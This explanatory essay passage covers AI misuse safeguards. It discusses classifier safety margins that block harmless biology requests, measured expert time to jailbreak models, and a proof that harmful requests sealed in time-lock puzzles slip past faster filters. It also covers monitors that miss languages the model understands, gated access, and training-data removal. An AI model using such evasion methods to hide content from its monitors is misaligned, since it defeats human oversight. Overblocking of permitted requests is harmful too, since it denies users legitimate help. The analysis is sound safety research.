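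Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because of the margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. SpamAssassin instead advised internet providers to lean towards letting more spam through. Anthropic reasons that a single successful attack in biology could be catastrophic, while a blocked user only gets a reply from a weaker model.

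At first the margin covered almost all of biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how Anthropic later removed most of these blocks. With advice from experts, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, then generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no before-and-after figure, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from less caution.

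Fable 5 also had safeguards, invisible to users, against some uses in AI development, similar to the hidden restrictions that TikTok creators suspected. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. It warned that false positives might rise while it refined the classifiers.

### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

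*Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma on the common wisdom in security that "no system is perfect". Sharma proposed judging a defence by the effort needed to get past it, since enough effort deters many people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023, measures roughly this effort.

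The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to defeat the older model's safeguards against biological misuse and over 7 hours to defeat the newer model's. They had defeated the safeguards of every system they had tested.

The comparison covers only two models and one team, and a method that was already public worked on the older model. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". A novice would presumably need much longer, but could copy an expert's method once someone publishes it, so the time to the first success may be a poor guide to how long later ones take.

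Protection is also very uneven. Davies describes a model whose safeguards took about 5 hours to defeat on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. For the same kind of request, recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Companies have put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, and some have put in much less than others. Someone who sees a model's offensive output on social media therefore learns little about how well its safeguards block requests for information on weapons.

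The institute found, in data from a public competition, that a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Davies attributes the progress to investment in separate classifiers and extra training. This suggests that more capable models won't necessarily recognize disguised requests and refuse them reliably without such help, though a science test is an imperfect measure of how well a model understands what a user wants.

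Attackers improve as well. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The trends report's figure of 7 hours predates that announcement and may be out of date.

Effort alone also doesn't show what an attacker gains. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with four components: how far the result exceeds what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack the method works for, how much work it takes to turn the output into an attack, and how easily others could find the method. In one example from the draft, a model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same reply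 would get the lowest rating. A rule based only on a reply's meaning would treat both cases alike.

### What a faster filter cannot catch

Most classifiers around a model are smaller and faster than the model itself, because otherwise they would double the computation needed for every reply. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no amount of training can make up for this difference in every case.

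Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can seal quickly but that takes a set amount of computing to open. Imagine a model with enough time to open such a puzzle and a filter without it. If the puzzle hides a harmful request, the model can read the request and the filter can't. The mathematicians also show how to make the prompt look like ordinary text, so the filter can't simply block everything that resembles a puzzle. For any filter F that runs much faster than the model,

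P(F blocks the prompt | harmful) ≈ P(F blocks the prompt | innocent)

A filter that blocks 0.05% of innocent prompts would therefore block only about 0.05% of these harmful ones. To block more of the harmful prompts, it would have to block about the same share of innocent ones.

The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have not proved, though they have a well-known candidate. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide something in. Most importantly, the theorem shows only that some model with this weakness exists, and the one in the proof is built to have it. Ball and colleagues admit that it is contrived, but they point out that weaknesses in computer security have looked contrived before, including one that led to the theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016.

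They also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. It concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a complicated business plan that covertly excludes certain customers. It has little bearing on plain instructions for making a weapon, because a competent reader can recognise those.

For ordinary products, the theorem mainly rules out a guarantee. It doesn't predict how often a classifier will fail against the disguises people actually use. But a milder version of the problem occurs in practice. The trends report warns that a weak monitor may not understand a language or code that the main model understands.

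The theorem also covers only filters outside the model. Anthropic's probe reads the model's own activations, which may contain some trace of a disguised request's meaning if the model has decoded it. A simple probe is not guaranteed to find that trace, but the proof still gives a reason to prefer a check that uses the model's internal processing over a separate filter that has to decode the request with less computing power.

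### Who is asking, and what else they have asked

Some requests remain ambiguous however good the classifier is. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses that both attackers and defenders need, low-risk uses, and harmless ones such as fixing known bugs. Breaking into a network is one high-risk use, since attackers do it and companies also hire specialists to do it to their own systems. Anthropic, which trains its models to refuse, says legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authority, which is the same objection Narayanan and Kapoor make.

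Anthropic handles these requests by selling one model in two forms. Fable blocks them for everyone, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and goes only to approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Mythos can therefore answer the exact request that Fable blocks, a difference that a rule based only on the text's wording or meaning could not produce.

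To be verified, customers have to prove what they do, which is presumably easier for a hospital or a large security firm than for a student or an independent researcher. Small email senders now have a similar problem establishing a reputation. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could also misuse an approved organisation's access, so the company providing the model still has to monitor how customers use it.

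Anthropic lists such monitoring among its safeguards and says it reviews past use for patterns of misuse. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that Fable's users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which would give reviewers a history to examine. Anthropic's posts about Fable 5's safeguards don't report how much misuse the monitoring finds or how many accounts it closes, so its contribution is much harder to judge than the classifiers'.

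The tests of those classifiers do suggest that it could be large. Attackers made 198,000 attempts to find one serious jailbreak in Anthropic's final design, and the bounty programme let them carry on after being blocked. Suppose a company closed any account after 50 blocked requests, and that half of all attempts were blocked. The attackers would then have needed about

(198,000 × 0.5) ÷ 50 ≈ 2,000 accounts

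Opening 2,000 accounts is possible, as spammers showed with free webmail, but it costs money and leaves traces. Closing accounts that repeatedly trigger the safety margin is less effective against someone who buys a finished jailbreak and needs only a few attempts. It would also punish harmless users whose work keeps triggering the margin, unless reviewers read their requests before closing their accounts.

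### Removing knowledge from the model and releasing its weights

Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which protects against misuse however a request is worded, because a model can't explain what it never learned. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that filtering data this way can prevent models from learning harmful skills while keeping useful ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective the method can be in practice.

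Leaving the material out may not remove skills that a model can pick up in other ways. In an invented example, a company's old model scores 40% on a hacking test. Its new model would score 90% if trained on cyberattack material, and it scores 80% without it. Leaving the material out has cancelled only a fifth of the gain:

(90 − 80) ÷ (90 − 40) = 20%

The rest of the gain could come from general programming ability, which the company would want to keep. The method may work better in biology, because some dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific facts and procedures that a model could not easily work out from harmless material.

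Removing training data is especially important for models whose weights the developer publishes. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, without the company's input and output classifiers, account reviews or customer checks. Refusal training comes with the weights, but the institute says that basic techniques can cheaply remove it. The developer can't recall the copies to fix a weakness, so rapid updating of the kind Peng and colleagues tested works only while a company runs the model itself. Of the safeguards in this section, only data removal still applies after the weights are published, though users with the right data could train some of the missing knowledge back in.

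Open models also limit how long the defences around closed ones remain useful. The trends report cites outside estimates that put open models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from similar figures that restricting access gains too little time to be of much use. The institute accepts that safeguards can't prevent all misuse, but thinks a delay is valuable if governments and companies use it to prepare. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders with early access to a model like Mythos could find and repair flaws before an open model makes them easy for anyone to find.
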